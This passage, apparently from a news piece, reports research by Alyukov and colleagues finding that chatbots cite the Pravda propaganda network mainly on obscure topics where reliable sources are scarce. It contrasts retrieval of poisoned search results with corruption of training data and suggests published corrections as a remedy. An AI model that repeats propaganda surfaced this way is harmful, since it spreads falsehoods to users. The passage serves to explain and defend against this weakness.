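Alyukov and colleagues also found that the references to Pravda appeared mainly when reliable websites had written little about the subject. A chatbot that searches the internet for an obscure rumour may find only the propagandists' version. This is a real weakness, but if the cause is a shortage of good sources, a newspaper or a government could help by publishing a clear correction that the chatbot can find. Developers would have to clean their training data if the network had corrupted the models themselves.
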